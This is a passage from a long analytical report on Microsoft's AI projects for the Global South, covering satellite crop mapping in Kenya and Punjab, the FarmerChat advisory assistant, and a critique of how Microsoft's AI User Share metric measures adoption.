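Errors in area and yield also multiply. Suppose a county has 10,000 hectares of maize yielding 1.8 tonnes each, a harvest of 18,000 tonnes. If the map overstates the area by 10 percent and the model overstates the yield by 15 percent, the forecast is 22,770 tonnes, and the ministry will expect nearly 5,000 tonnes too much. A warning needs less precision than a forecast. If the county's maize scores 0.5 at flowering instead of its usual 0.8, officials know enough to send someone to look.

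Records collected on the ground are scarce. NASA Harvest notes that most countries in Sub-Saharan Africa do not assess yields consistently or on time, and that ordinary farm censuses are rarely usable for this purpose. Catherine Nakalembe, who leads its Africa programme, spent every July and August from 2010 to 2016 walking across small farms in Eastern Africa to record what was growing there, according to Maryland Today's *Growing Resilience From the Ground Up*.

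Many of those farms were no bigger than three acres. Europe's Sentinel satellites provide free images at 10-metre resolution, so a three-acre farm covers about 120 pixels, which is enough to recognise a single crop. But many smallholders plant maize and beans in the same rows, so every pixel contains both crops.

The International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI) has already used satellite images to map the main crops of Nandi County in western Kenya, as its *From space to soil* describes. ADAPT-Kenya promises to take on the harder task of mapping crops nationally, on a regular schedule and with documented accuracy.

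#### Who does what

| Partner | Role |
|---|---|
| Ministry of Agriculture and Livestock Development | Leads the project; Kenyan institutions will own and run the system |
| Kenya Space Agency | Core partner within the Kenyan government |
| Microsoft's AI for Good Lab | Coordinates the project with NASA Harvest, applies AI to the satellite data and shares the cost |
| NASA Harvest | Coordinates with the Lab and brings in universities and research institutes for technical support |
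| East Africa Grain Council | Works with farmers and checks maps and forecasts in the field |
| FAO | Connects the work to its own ESTELLA project, so that the systems fit together |
| UNDP AI Hub for Sustainable Development | Supports the project; the partners have not announced a specific task for it |
| Gates Foundation | Shares the cost with Microsoft's Lab |

The grain council has local offices, called Grain Trade Business Hubs, whose staff can visit fields to check whether those mapped as maize are actually growing it. It also runs a market information network with prices, trade flows and warehouse stocks. These figures make a forecast much more useful, because a poor harvest is less dangerous when the warehouses are full.

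The forecasts are mainly for people who make decisions about many farms. The ministry can plan imports or relief, an insurer can decide where to pay, and a county can send its extension officers, the public advisers who visit farmers, to the worst areas. A farmer can already see when her maize is dying, but she benefits if the forecast leads to an insurance payment or affordable grain.

Traders could also use an early forecast of shortage to buy up grain before others know. NASA Harvest says the partners will release the data regularly as a public good, which should reduce that advantage if everyone gets the forecast at the same time.

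#### Progress since February

Smith and Crampton announced ADAPT-Kenya as a "new AI initiative" on 17 February, a week after Kenya launched Crop Measurement and Evaluation (CroME), a project of the agriculture ministry, Microsoft's Lab and NASA Harvest. Kenya Space Agency's *Launch of the CroME Initiative* (2026) describes the launch event in Nairobi on 10–11 February. CroME's planned maps and forecasts closely match ADAPT-Kenya's aims, so CroME is probably an earlier name for the same project or a component of it.

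The partners then launched ADAPT-Kenya itself, which the grain council reported on 5 June (EAGC, 2026). Formal agreements seem to have followed. The University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers are Helping Kenya Create its Own Agricultural Data Infrastructure*, apparently published in September, includes a photograph of more than twenty people at an ADAPT-Kenya meeting, several holding signed documents.

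The partners do not appear to have released a national crop map, an accuracy figure or a forecast by early December, so nobody can yet judge whether the system works. The lack of published results isn't alarming, since a model needs at least one season of field records.

#### How local it is

ADAPT-Kenya chose its problem well. Kenyan officials were complaining about scattered farm data independently of Microsoft, and the agriculture ministry has written a policy to deal with it. But there is no sign that farmers had much say in the choice, and smallholders might well have named the price of fertiliser as their biggest problem.

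NASA Harvest promises that the tool will have open models, interchangeable parts and a design that doesn't depend on any single platform, and that the technical experts will work inside Kenyan institutions. If the partners keep to this, the ministry could move the system off Microsoft's cloud and avoid much of the dependence that worries critics of foreign providers.

Control of the data is less settled. Kenyan institutions are supposed to own the system, but in August the rules for farm data were still a draft (Ministry of Agriculture and Livestock Development, *Draft Kenya Agricultural Data, Information and Digital Policy*, 2026), and a bill on agricultural information is still only a proposal. National ownership would not necessarily give farmers control. When Digital Green (2023), a development organisation, launched a data-sharing platform with Kenya's agricultural research body, it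 said that farmers often neither own nor control the data about them.

Microsoft's Lab and the Gates Foundation are funding the project, but they have not announced how much they will give, for how long, or who will take over when their funding ends.

### Rice fields in Punjab

Farmers in Punjab traditionally raise rice seedlings in a nursery, transplant them into a flooded field and keep the field under water. Most of the water comes from underground. The water table is falling by about 42 centimetres a year, partly because farmers get free electricity for their pumps. *Remote Sensing Reveals Adoption of Sustainable Rice Farming Practices Across Punjab, India* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2025) cites a forecast that the water table will drop below 300 metres by 2039.

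Rice farmers can save 20 to 40 percent of their water with direct seeding, which means sowing rice straight into the field instead of transplanting it. They can save up to 30 percent with alternate wetting and drying, which means letting the field dry out before flooding it again.

The Nature Conservancy, an American environmental charity, teaches both methods through a programme called PRANA. The charity didn't know how many farmers across the state were using them, because surveys were too expensive. Researchers from the charity, the University of California, Berkeley, and Microsoft's AI for Good Lab set out to use satellite data to count the fields where the methods were in use.

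#### How the system works

Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account in *Machine Learning for Sustainable Rice Production*. They used radar images from the Sentinel-1 satellite because rice grows during the monsoon and radar passes through cloud. The satellite sends out radio pulses and measures how much comes back. Calm water reflects the pulses away, so a flooded field looks dark, while soil and plants return more of the signal.

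PRANA's field teams recorded how farmers managed 1,283 fields in the 2024 season. Of these, 420 were direct-seeded, 452 used alternate wetting and drying, and 411 followed the traditional method. For each field, the researchers turned a season of radar readings into a curve and measured its peaks and troughs. They added summaries from two existing AI models for satellite data, one of them Google's AlphaEarth. They then trained a program that combines many small decision rules to match these patterns to the three methods.

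They trained it on 90 percent of the fields and tested it on the rest. The last column below shows the score of a program that always gives the most common answer, calculated from the number of fields of each type.

| What the program had to decide | Best accuracy | Always giving the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-seeded or transplanted? | 80 percent | 67 percent |
| Periodically dried or always flooded? | 74 percent | 65 percent |
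| Which of the three methods? | 62 percent | 35 percent |

These are useful improvements, but the test covered only about 130 fields, so chance could move the 80 percent figure by seven points either way. The figures also come from the best of eleven combinations of inputs, so they slightly overstate performance.

Shah and colleagues argue that asking about sowing and irrigation separately works better than asking about all three methods at once. They acknowledge that the comparison is partly unfair, because choosing between two answers is easier than choosing among three. When they combined the two answers into one, accuracy fell back to about 60 percent. Separating the questions is useful mainly because it shows which answer to trust.

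The irrigation result is less reliable than the others. Farmers who alternate wetting and drying water their fields every four to ten days, but the satellite passed over only every 12, so it missed most of the cycles. When Shah and colleagues gave the program data from different parts of the season, it did reasonably well without the irrigation months and worse without the early ones. They found that it was mostly detecting when the farmers had planted, which happened to differ between the groups in 2024. If planting dates shift, the program could fail without warning.

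#### Three million fields

The researchers therefore mapped only direct seeding across the whole state, covering about three million fields. Direct-seeded fields made up a third of the test data, but Punjab's government recorded only 253,328 acres of them, about 3 percent of the state's rice area.

False alarms are a much bigger problem when direct-seeded fields are rare. Suppose the program finds 60 percent of direct-seeded fields and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others, which would make it roughly 80 percent accurate on the test data. Of 1,000 ordinary fields, about 30 would be direct-seeded. The program would find 18 of them and wrongly flag 97 others, so about five out of six flagged fields would be mistakes. These rates are only an illustration, but the real map showed more direct seeding than the government's records in every district except the top three.

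The map's average error was about 12,000 acres per district, roughly as large as the government's average of about 11,000 acres for each of Punjab's 23 districts. The map was better at ranking districts, with a correlation of 0.69 between its figures and the government's. An official could use it to choose where to send trainers, but not to report how much water the state had saved.

The government's figures are also an unreliable standard, because they come from farmers' applications for a payment of 1,500 rupees an acre, before anyone had checked the claims. Shah and colleagues cite a newspaper report that 69 percent of such claims in neighbouring Haryana were fake. Satellite monitoring could help inspectors decide which claims to check, but it is far too inaccurate to justify refusing an individual farmer's payment.

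Very small farms may also be missing. The program that draws field boundaries found only 57 percent of the plots under one hectare in an area where the researchers knew the true boundaries.

#### The 150,000 farmers

Smith and Crampton write that groundwater depletion "prompted 150,000 farmers in Punjab to adopt water-saving methods". In their account, the AI tracks this change but did not cause it.

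Even the number of adopters is doubtful. According to Shah and colleagues, PRANA trained about 150,000 farmers, but a trained farmer may keep flooding the field. The direct-seeded fields in the survey averaged 2.7 acres. If every trained farmer had direct-seeded one field of that size, Punjab would have had about 405,000 direct-seeded acres, 60 percent more than the government recorded. Some will have chosen alternate wetting and drying instead, but it is unlikely that all 150,000 adopted either method.

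#### An open tool without an owner

The Punjab project passes the test on changing the tool more clearly than the other two tests. The code and dataset are online, the satellite images are free, and the program needs little enough computing power for an Indian university to retrain it. The project only partly passes the test on choosing the problem. India's own water board has documented the groundwater shortage as a local emergency, but the request for a map came from a foreign charity's programme. Publishing the data gives everyone access to it but gives the farmers no say in how others use it.

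Nobody seems to have taken on the system's upkeep. Shah and colleagues say it needs field checks before anyone relies on it, and they have tested it on only one season. There is no sign yet that Punjab's government uses it. Mitti Labs (2025), a company with its own satellite AI and field staff, announced in August 2025 that it was joining PRANA, so The Nature Conservancy has other options.

### A question for Project Gecko

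Project Gecko gives advice to individual farmers. Microsoft Research runs it with Digital Green, which began as a project inside Microsoft Research India. For nearly two decades, Digital Green has collected videos in which farming communities share what they know, and it now has more than 10,000 in over 40 languages and dialects. According to Microsoft Research's *Advancing AI to meet needs of the global majority*, the videos were hard to search, so much of that knowledge went unused. Digital Green also runs FarmerChat, an AI assistant that farmers can talk to.

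Suppose a farmer in Nyeri County, in central Kenya, finds holes in her maize leaves and asks FarmerChat in Kikuyu what to do. The Paza speech models turn her recording into text. Farming words make transcription harder because the name of a pest or tool can change from one district to the next.

The Multimodal Critical Thinking Agent, or MMCTAgent, then breaks her question into smaller ones, such as which pest leaves holes like these and how to treat it, and searches the video library for answers. "Multimodal" means that the agent can use speech, pictures and video as well as text. It examines the pictures in each video as well as the transcript. The transcript alone would leave out the dose when a farmer says "use this much" and holds up a bottle cap.

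The agent drafts an answer, and a component called the critic checks it. The farmer can get the answer as text in English and audio in Kikuyu, along with a video that starts at the useful part, which saves time and mobile data. Tanuja Ganu of Microsoft Research India gives the example of a 30-minute video that starts at 3 minutes 50 seconds and answers the question in about two minutes.

Basing the answer on local videos is a sensible precaution, because a general chatbot might recommend a product that no shop in Nyeri sells, while a video from the area is more likely to use what farmers there can buy. The system can still make mistakes at each step. If speech recognition, search, answering and translation are each correct 90 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, all four will be correct only 66 percent of the time. The critic will catch some errors, but it is less likely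 to catch a misheard pest name, because the answer may be correct for the pest named in the transcript.

#### Results from the field

Microsoft Research studied FarmerChat with more than 130 farmers in Kenya and India, and says answers, ease of use and trust all improved compared with general AI models. Its *Project Gecko* calls the improvements in the Kenyan pilots "measurable", but neither account gives the measurements.

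The closest evidence of results on a farm is a comment from Lakshmi Devi, a farmer in Bihar, India. She says she used to ask neighbours and fertiliser dealers for advice without knowing whether they were right. Now she asks FarmerChat and is "seeing better results in our fields". Her account is plausible, especially since dealers profit from selling fertiliser. But she is only one farmer, Microsoft chose to quote her, and a good monsoon could also explain the improvement.

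Trust is also an ambiguous result, because a farmer who trusts the assistant more will follow both its good and its bad advice more often. Microsoft Research could make the finding far more useful by asking local extension officers to grade a few hundred answers without knowing which system produced them.

#### Farmers as advisers

Microsoft Research chose to work on farming because it sees the sector as a way to improve health, education and resilience to climate change at once. The researchers also wanted to show that AI from one setting could work in another, and they built the project on VeLLM, a Microsoft platform behind a lesson-planning assistant for Indian teachers. Farmers had more influence over the details of FarmerChat than over the choice of sector. After the studies, the team had the chatbot ask clarifying questions, follow up on earlier advice and let farmers share answers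 with one another.

Digital Green curates the videos, which is better than leaving that to Microsoft. Microsoft Research says it can keep improving the models with user data, but it doesn't explain who owns the recordings of farmers' questions or whether a farmer can have hers deleted. It also trained the Paza models partly on proprietary data, which outsiders cannot reuse.

Microsoft has put the MMCTAgent code on GitHub, where any developer can copy and change it, but a small Kenyan organisation would also need skilled programmers and money to run the models. Project Gecko has an advantage over many pilots because Digital Green existed long before the project and has its own reasons to keep FarmerChat going. It is unclear whether Digital Green can afford to do so, since every question costs money to answer.

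### Small AI and larger obstacles

In October 2026, the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* made a case for projects like these, arguing that most developing economies will gain more from adapting existing AI to local languages, data and industries than from building the most advanced models. It calls cheap tools for specific tasks "small AI" and says they can already help farmers, teachers and health workers where bandwidth and computing power are limited.

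The Punjab program fits this description almost perfectly. Project Gecko fits it fairly well, because its researchers use small language models that need less computing power. The Bank also recommends that African countries share the high fixed costs of digital infrastructure, which supports the plan to extend ADAPT-Kenya to neighbouring countries instead of building a new system in each one.

If small, adapted tools bring the largest gains, these inexpensive projects may do more for farmers than spending a much larger part of the $50 billion on data centres. However, the Bank doesn't dismiss data centres. It points out that Sub-Saharan Africa has 18 percent of the world's people but 0.6 percent of its data centre capacity, and even small tools need computing capacity.

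Its main warning is that technology is no longer the biggest bottleneck. Countries also need reliable power, organised data, skills, competent management and institutions that can put AI to use. About 900 million people in Sub-Saharan Africa are offline, so FarmerChat cannot reach them directly, although an extension officer or a community hub could ask it questions on their behalf. The Bank lists gaps in adult literacy among the obstacles in South Asia. Project Gecko's spoken answers help people who cannot read, but they do not solve the problem of unreliable power.

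*Closing the Adoption Gap* (2026), a study by the think tank New America, also looks beyond technical capability to what encourages and inhibits AI adoption in the Global South. Microsoft's own reports on these projects concentrate on capability, such as how accurately a program recognises a field or how good an answer is. They contain much less about whether anyone changed a decision as a result.

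Britain's foreign office (FCDO) saw a similar gap in Kenya. Its *AI for climate smart agriculture and food security in Kenya* calls for a study of "critical evidence gaps", including how well AI works in real conditions. The call closed ten days after Microsoft's announcement. Microsoft and its partners were therefore starting a national system before anyone had good evidence of what such tools achieve on Kenyan farms. That is defensible, because some of the evidence can only come from trying the tools, but it makes published results more important.

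#### One more platform

Kenya already has several farm data projects. Digital Green and the national research body opened their data-sharing platform in 2023. The agricultural research network CGIAR has helped set up data hubs in six African countries, including Kenya, to turn weather and farm data into advice. The grain council has its market network. According to ITWeb Africa's *Kenya unveils data policy to boost farm innovation*, the government wrote its draft policy because such platforms work in isolation. ADAPT-Kenya could connect them or become another isolated system.

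Nakalembe's earlier work suggests how to avoid this. LandLinks' *Weaving Satellite Data into an Ecosystem of Farmer Support* describes Crop Monitors, a project in Kenya and five other African countries that combines satellite data with reports from the ground. Each country already had a crop reporting procedure, so Nakalembe added the satellite data to it and involved extension officers from the start. Officers are more likely to use a map in a crop report they already file than one on a separate website.

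The system then needs upkeep. Farmers change crops, new pests arrive and satellites fail, so a model trained on this year's fields gets worse unless people collect new records. The sums need not be large. If a field visit cost $20, an assumed figure, 5,000 visits would cost $100,000 a season. But Kenya would have to pay for the visits, the analysts and the computing every season for as long as it used the forecasts. Microsoft and the Gates Foundation could make this easier by announcing now when their support will end, so that the ministry has time to budget for the cost.

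## How Microsoft measures AI use, and whether that can show results

The fifth part of Microsoft's programme is measurement. Smith and Crampton say Microsoft is investing more in research and data sharing so that the spread of AI becomes "something we can measure and shape, not just observe". The company's main measure is the AI User Share, the estimated share of people aged 15 to 64 in an economy who use generative AI. Microsoft published the first figures in November 2025 and updated them in January, May and September 2026.

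Microsoft measures AI use with telemetry, the usage data that Windows computers send to the company unless their owners opt out. The data cover visits to other companies' chatbots as well as Microsoft's own, which makes them unusually useful. But they contain little about phones or other kinds of computer, so Microsoft has to estimate the rest.

### From Windows computers to a national figure

Misra and colleagues set out the method in their technical paper. An invented country shows how it works:

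1. Of the Windows users who share their data, 20 percent visit at least one of 19 AI services. The list includes ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek as well as Microsoft's own Copilot.
2. The country's device factor, which stands for the proportion of working-age people with a computer or tablet, is 0.4. Multiplying 20 percent by 0.4 gives 8 percent, the people who use AI on a computer.
3. Phones carry 1.5 times as much web traffic there as computers do. Assuming that AI use follows the same pattern, 1.5 × 8, or 12 percent, use AI on a phone.
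4. Some people do both. If the two habits are unrelated, the overlap is 8 percent of 12 percent, or 0.96 percent.
5. The AI User Share is 8 + 12 − 0.96 = 19.04 percent.

The calculation also makes several adjustments for missing or thin data. Misra and colleagues leave out anyone with less than 90 minutes of recorded use in a month, or three minutes a day, because such people may do most of their browsing on another device. Suppose 1,000 people send data. If 120 of the 600 regular users visit AI sites and only 20 of the 400 light users do, the filter raises the share from 14 to 20 percent. The calculation then applies that 20 percent to everyone with a computer, including light users. This is reasonable in Oslo, where a light user probably has another laptop at work, but in a town with daily power cuts, someone who uses a computer for an hour a month may not use computers much.

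Misra and colleagues blend a country's own figure with the global average where fewer people than usual share their data, mostly in parts of Europe. If a country has half the average sharing rate, the two figures count equally. For example, if 40 percent of its Windows users visit AI sites and the global average is 20 percent, it enters the calculation at 30 percent. This keeps small, unrepresentative samples from producing extreme results. It also lowers the figures for high-use countries, many of them European, which probably makes the gap between North and South look slightly smaller than it is.

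The device factor needs the most explanation. Misra and colleagues estimate how many computers and tablets a country has per working-age person, then convert that ratio to a scale:

factor = 0.1 + 0.9 × (country's ratio − lowest ratio) ÷ (90th-percentile ratio − lowest ratio)

The country with the fewest devices per person gets a factor of 0.1, and a country at the 90th percentile gets 1. If those two countries have 0.02 and 0.82 devices per person, a country with 0.10 gets a factor of 0.19, which is nearly double its actual ratio. The lowest country's factor is five times its actual ratio.

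Misra and colleagues say that without the 0.1 floor, estimates for such places could be "unrealistically low", but they don't explain how they know what is realistic. The best argument for the floor is that people in poor countries share computers, so a device in a school or an internet café may have ten users. But nobody has measured whether 0.1 is the right allowance, and the floor matters most in countries with the weakest data.

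### Phones

In the invented country, Microsoft has records for the 8 percent, but most of the rest is based on an assumption. Even more of the estimate is assumed in much of Africa and South Asia, where phones carry a larger share of web traffic. With a ratio of three to one, Microsoft would never have observed about three quarters of a country's estimated AI users. Misra and colleagues concede that their assumptions about phones are difficult to validate.

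The overlap is also uncertain. People who use ChatGPT on a desktop computer are surely more likely than others to use it on a phone, so the true overlap is larger than 0.96 percent and the method overestimates total use. Misra and colleagues expect the overestimate to be slight, but in the example, if every desktop user also used AI on a phone, the total would be 12 percent instead of 19.

A rule for extreme cases can also distort the estimates. When a country's ratio of phone to computer traffic is more than 1.8 times the regional average, Misra and colleagues replace it with that average. Suppose the regional average is 2, which puts the cutoff at 3.6, and two neighbouring countries each have 4 percent of people using AI on computers. A country with a ratio of 3.5 keeps it and scores 17.4 percent, while one with a ratio of 3.7 is assigned the average of 2 and scores 11.7 percent, even though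 its people use phones more. A country whose ratio rose past the cutoff between two reports would appear to lose AI users.

### Countries that share a number

Misra and colleagues had enough data to make separate estimates for 111 of the 147 economies. They gave each of the other 36 the average of a regional group. These include Nigeria, Ethiopia and the Democratic Republic of Congo, which each have more than 100 million people.

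Nigeria, Ghana and Niger have the same AI User Share, 8.71 percent. The same table implies that about 69 percent of people in Ghana are online, compared with 24 percent in Niger, so the two countries' true rates of AI use are very unlikely to match.

This makes the figures a poor guide to results in some of the countries where Microsoft works. Malawi shares a single figure with Angola, Madagascar and Mozambique, and has roughly a sixth of the group's people. If a better Chichewa chatbot doubled AI use in Malawi from 9 to 18 percent, the group's average would rise by about one and a half points, assuming countries are weighted by population. The published figures for Angola and Madagascar would rise by the same amount, although hardly anyone in either country speaks Chichewa. Kenya and India have their own estimates, 7.8 and 14.2 percent in the first half of 2025, so Microsoft could at least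 track its two best-documented partner countries separately.

### The gap between North and South

Microsoft uses the AI User Share to argue that the AI divide is widening. The figures for 2025 come from its January report and those for early 2026 from its May report. Those for the second quarter come from a story by the Thai news agency สำนักข่าวอินโฟเควสท์ (2026) about the September report, which appears to be the latest.

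| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap in AI adoption between the North and the South has grown by more than a quarter in percentage points but has hardly changed as a ratio. Microsoft wrote in its January report that adoption in the North "grew nearly twice as fast", which is true in percentage points (1.8 against 1.0), but both groups grew by about 8 percent relative to where they started. In the latest quarter, the South grew slightly faster in relative terms, by 5.2 percent against 4.7 percent in the North.

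Microsoft's lists of the fastest-growing countries also depend on the measure. The January report ranks countries by percentage points gained, and the top ten are all high-income economies. In May, Microsoft ranked them by relative growth since the first half of 2025, and Mongolia, Laos, Uzbekistan and Cambodia made the top fifteen. The lists also cover different periods, but a country that starts at 5 percent can't easily gain as many points as one that starts at 40 percent.

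At its recent pace of about three percentage points a year, the South would reach the North's early-2025 level of AI use in 2028, more than three years after the North did. But the South has more users. In the second quarter, 28.8 percent of working-age people in the North used AI, compared with 16.2 percent in the South and 18.8 percent worldwide. These figures imply that the North has about a fifth of the world's working-age population. On that basis, roughly 690 million of the world's billion AI users live in the South, as do two thirds of those who have started using AI since early 2025.

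"Widening" is therefore accurate, but it is the most pessimistic of several fair descriptions. The gap in percentage points is also a poor test of the programme. It widens as long as both groups grow at similar relative rates, even if Microsoft's work in the South is going well. Once the North has few people left to start using AI, the gap will shrink whether or not the programme has had any effect.

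#### Where the Gulf belongs

Neither the January nor the May report defines the Global North or the Global South in its text. The Thai agency describes the North as wealthy industrial countries, such as the United States, South Korea and Israel, and the South as developing countries in Africa, Latin America and parts of Asia. The United Arab Emirates fits neither description well.

Under UN Trade and Development's definition, which puts the Gulf in the South, the North would have about 16 percent of the world's working-age population. Microsoft's figures imply about 20 percent, so its North seems to include some 200 million more working-age people. The Gulf states could be part of Microsoft's North, but their populations are too small to account for the difference, and it could include Turkey or Central Asia instead. China must be in the South, because including it would raise the North's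 share far above a fifth.

Moving the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait from one group to the other would change the gap by a little over half a point, about as much as it grew in the latest quarter. But a fixed classification would not by itself create the upward trend. The greater problem is that Microsoft may be counting its Gulf spending in one group and its Gulf AI users in the other. Smith and Crampton count Middle Eastern data centres as spending that serves the Global South, while the diffusion reports may put the Gulf in the North.

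The Emirati newspaper البيان's *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026) gives the UAE's figure as 73.3 percent, the same as the Thai agency. IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese account of the September report, gives 70.1 percent, but that is the previous quarter's number.

### Checks from outside

Misra and colleagues compare their results with a 2024 World Bank study by Yan Liu and He Wang, who ranked economies by visits to ChatGPT's website per internet user. Singapore ranks high in both, and Misra and colleagues report that the results also generally agree on the United States and Canada. The results differ sharply for small places. Brunei, Suriname and St Kitts and Nevis are at or near the top of the World Bank ranking, probably because a few heavy users can produce much of a tiny country's traffic.

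The World Bank method counts visits, so one person who opens ChatGPT fifty times counts as much as fifty people who open it once. It also leaves out people who are offline and people who use a different chatbot. Leaving out other chatbots matters in the South. In January, Microsoft estimated that DeepSeek had 89 percent of the market in China and 49 percent in Cuba, and that its use in Africa was two to four times the level in other regions. The AI User Share is the better measure of how many people use AI. But the two measures' agreement on rich countries is little evidence that Microsoft has the right figure for Zambia.

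A survey offers a rough check on the level of AI use, but not on the ranking. Misra and colleagues cite Pew Research Center findings, published in March 2024, that 23 percent of American adults, but only 6 percent of those aged 65 and over, had tried ChatGPT. That works out at about 28 percent of adults under 65. Microsoft's figure for the United States in the first half of 2025, which covers 19 services instead of one, was 26.3 percent.

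Pew counted people who had ever tried ChatGPT, while Microsoft counts people who used AI during the period, so the two need not match. But AI use was growing fast, so Microsoft's number still looks low. One possible reason is that Americans who use AI a lot are more likely than others to own a Mac, which Windows telemetry doesn't cover. An error of several points in a country with such good data is a reason to be cautious about the published figure of 8.71 percent for Nigeria.

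Readers can also misunderstand what the measure counts. MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026) says the September report is about how many people use AI daily, but Microsoft counts anyone who used it during the period. Microsoft's own January report carelessly says that roughly one in six people worldwide use AI, although its 16.3 percent refers to people of working age. Unless many children and pensioners also use AI, the proportion of all people is closer to one in ten.

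Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* (2025) gives another figure, 1.2 billion people who have used AI tools in less than three years. The AI User Share for the first half of 2025 implies only about 800 million users. The figures could both be right if a third of the people who had tried AI had stopped using it or were using it in ways Microsoft's method doesn't detect.

### Use without benefit

A student who copies an essay from ChatGPT and a nurse who uses it to check a dose each count as one user in the AI User Share. Misra and colleagues describe no minimum amount of AI use, so someone who uses a chatbot only once also counts. In both its January and May reports, Microsoft acknowledges that "no single metric is perfect", promises further indicators, and says it wants to know how adoption advances science and productivity.

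AI use can be high well before any benefit is visible. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, found that AI use was growing rapidly among American consumers and firms, but its effect on productivity growth appeared to be small so far. Most firms were not using AI very intensively, or at all.

Smith and Crampton justify the programme by the prospect of catch-up growth, so the lack of any measure of benefit is a serious omission. If AI use in Kenya doubled while maize yields, exam results and wages stayed the same, the AI User Share would still make the programme look successful. The World Bank trial in Benin City produced better evidence because it tested whether students had learned more English, rather than whether they had used Copilot.

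### Code and cloud data

Microsoft has other data that come closer to measuring productive work, from GitHub, which it owns and where programmers store and share code. According to the May report, developers made 380 million pushes, or uploads of changes, in the first quarter of 2026, up 78 percent from 213 million a year earlier.

India does well on these measures. Smith and Crampton report that it has 24 million developers on GitHub, the second-largest national community, and that the number has grown by more than 26 percent a year since 2020. Indian developers also rank second in contributions to public generative AI projects. They are building with AI, which may matter more for the economy than only chatting with it.

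Pushes are becoming less useful as a measure of human activity, however, because AI agents make them too. The May report counts 2.3 million pull requests, which are proposals to add changes to a project, associated with AI coding agents in March 2026, about 28 times as many as in May 2025. The report mistakenly describes merged pull requests as a measure of downloads. One programmer in Bengaluru with ten agents can now make more pushes than a whole office used to. A rise in a country's total may therefore come from the same people doing more, and the total doesn't measure AI use by farmers or teachers.

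Smith and Crampton also describe two newer sources of data. Microsoft can look at which AI models programmers use in public code on GitHub, though this leaves out most commercial software, which companies keep private. It can also add up usage on Azure Foundry, its service for building applications with AI models, without identifying individual customers. The Foundry data cover only Microsoft's customers, so if a Kenyan start-up moves its chatbot from Google's cloud to Microsoft's, Foundry use in Kenya goes up even though the country uses no more AI than before.

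GitHub has long supplied data to the OECD's AI Policy Observatory, a collection of national AI policies and statistics, and to the Global Innovation Index of WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. The new data from GitHub and Foundry are for the World Bank's Global AI Adoption Index. Smith and Crampton called the index "forthcoming" in February, and the Bank does not appear to have published it by early December.

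The index could give governments a figure that doesn't come from a company selling AI, but it would be only partly independent because some of the data would be Microsoft's. Its value as a check will depend on how much data the Bank gets from other sources, such as household surveys or other cloud companies, and on whether it also publishes results without Microsoft's data.

### Effects that the AI User Share would miss or invent

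A real success might not show up in the AI User Share, because Microsoft's method could overlook the people its language and farming projects reach. The 19 services do not include FarmerChat, Digital Green's assistant for farmers, so a farmer in Nyeri who asks it about maize pests every day does not count as an AI user unless she also uses a service on the list. A college in Lilongwe that ran Microsoft's own Chichewa model on a laptop would not be counted either. If 300 members of a cooperative took turns on one Windows computer at a community hub, the telemetry would show a single device.

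The AI User Share can also rise without any increase in AI use. When a network company brings a rural area online, people mostly connect by phone, which raises the country's ratio of phone to computer traffic. In the invented country, a rise in that ratio from 1.5 to 1.8 would lift the share from 19.0 to 21.2 percent, even if none of the new phone users used AI. Microsoft would then record a gain of about two points from extending internet access alone.

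The two errors are hard to compare because Microsoft doesn't publish the parts of the calculation for each country. If it published the desktop estimate and the phone ratio with the total, readers could see whether Kenya's figure had risen because more Windows users were visiting AI sites or because Kenyans had bought more phones.

### Finding out whether the programme worked

If Microsoft spends the $50 billion it forecast and the South's AI User Share nearly doubles to 30 percent in 2030, that would not show that the spending caused the increase. The share was already rising when Microsoft announced the programme, and it also rose in countries where the company spent nothing extra.

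Other causes can have very large effects on AI use. Misra and colleagues estimate that after DeepSeek released its free chatbot in January 2025, AI use in China rose from 8 to 20 percent of the working-age population, reaching more than 195 million people. Their data on China are incomplete, but the estimate implies nearly 120 million new users from one change in the market. By the same measure, the whole Global South gained about 130 million users between the first half of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. A popular new app or a price cut by OpenAI could easily hide the effect of a training scheme.

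Simply comparing countries by Microsoft's spending per person and their AI use would be misleading, as the UAE shows. Microsoft has invested billions of dollars there, and the country's AI User Share rose from 59.4 to 73.3 percent in about a year. The UAE would probably be far ahead on both measures, but it led the ranking for AI use before the programme existed. In January Microsoft credited the government, which appointed an AI minister in 2017 and was using AI in public services years before ChatGPT. Microsoft also cited a survey in which trust in AI was about 67 percent in the UAE, compared with 32 percent in the United States. It has also said that its challenge in the UAE was keeping up with demand, so high AI use attracted at least some of the investment.

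A convincing test needs a comparison between similar places. For example, a partner might bring broadband to one group of Kenyan districts in 2027 and to another in 2028. If AI use rose from 8 to 14 percent in the first group during 2027, and from 7 to 11 percent in the second, the network's effect would be about two points, and the other four would probably have come anyway. Districts still waiting for broadband are a better comparison than districts nobody plans to connect, because companies build first where they expect customers.

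Training would be easier to test. Microsoft cannot start at 200,000 Indian schools and colleges on the same day, so it could choose the order at random. Researchers could then compare those that had started with those still waiting, at very little extra cost, and look at lesson quality and exam results as well as AI use.

The table lists what such a test would need and how much of it existed in early December 2026.

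| What a test needs | What exists |
|---|---|
| Figures from before the programme | Country estimates from 2025, but only group averages for 36 economies |
| Similar places without the programme, or with a later start | No published comparison, though the phased work of network partners and Indian schools would allow one |
| Spending by country and year | Multi-year plans for India and a few others; capital spending over several years for the UAE; no full breakdown |
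| AI use below the national level | Not in the public series |
| A target for AI use | None; the programme has targets for training and money |
| A check by somebody else | The World Bank index, still to come and partly dependent on Microsoft's data |

Smith and Crampton say that Microsoft's evidence creates "a common empirical baseline to track progress over time". That is fair for India and Kenya if "progress" means AI use in each country as a whole, but the baseline cannot separate Microsoft's contribution from everyone else's. Microsoft also has no estimates from before the investment, because its first ones cover the first half of 2025, when it was already investing in the South at the rate needed to reach $50 billion.

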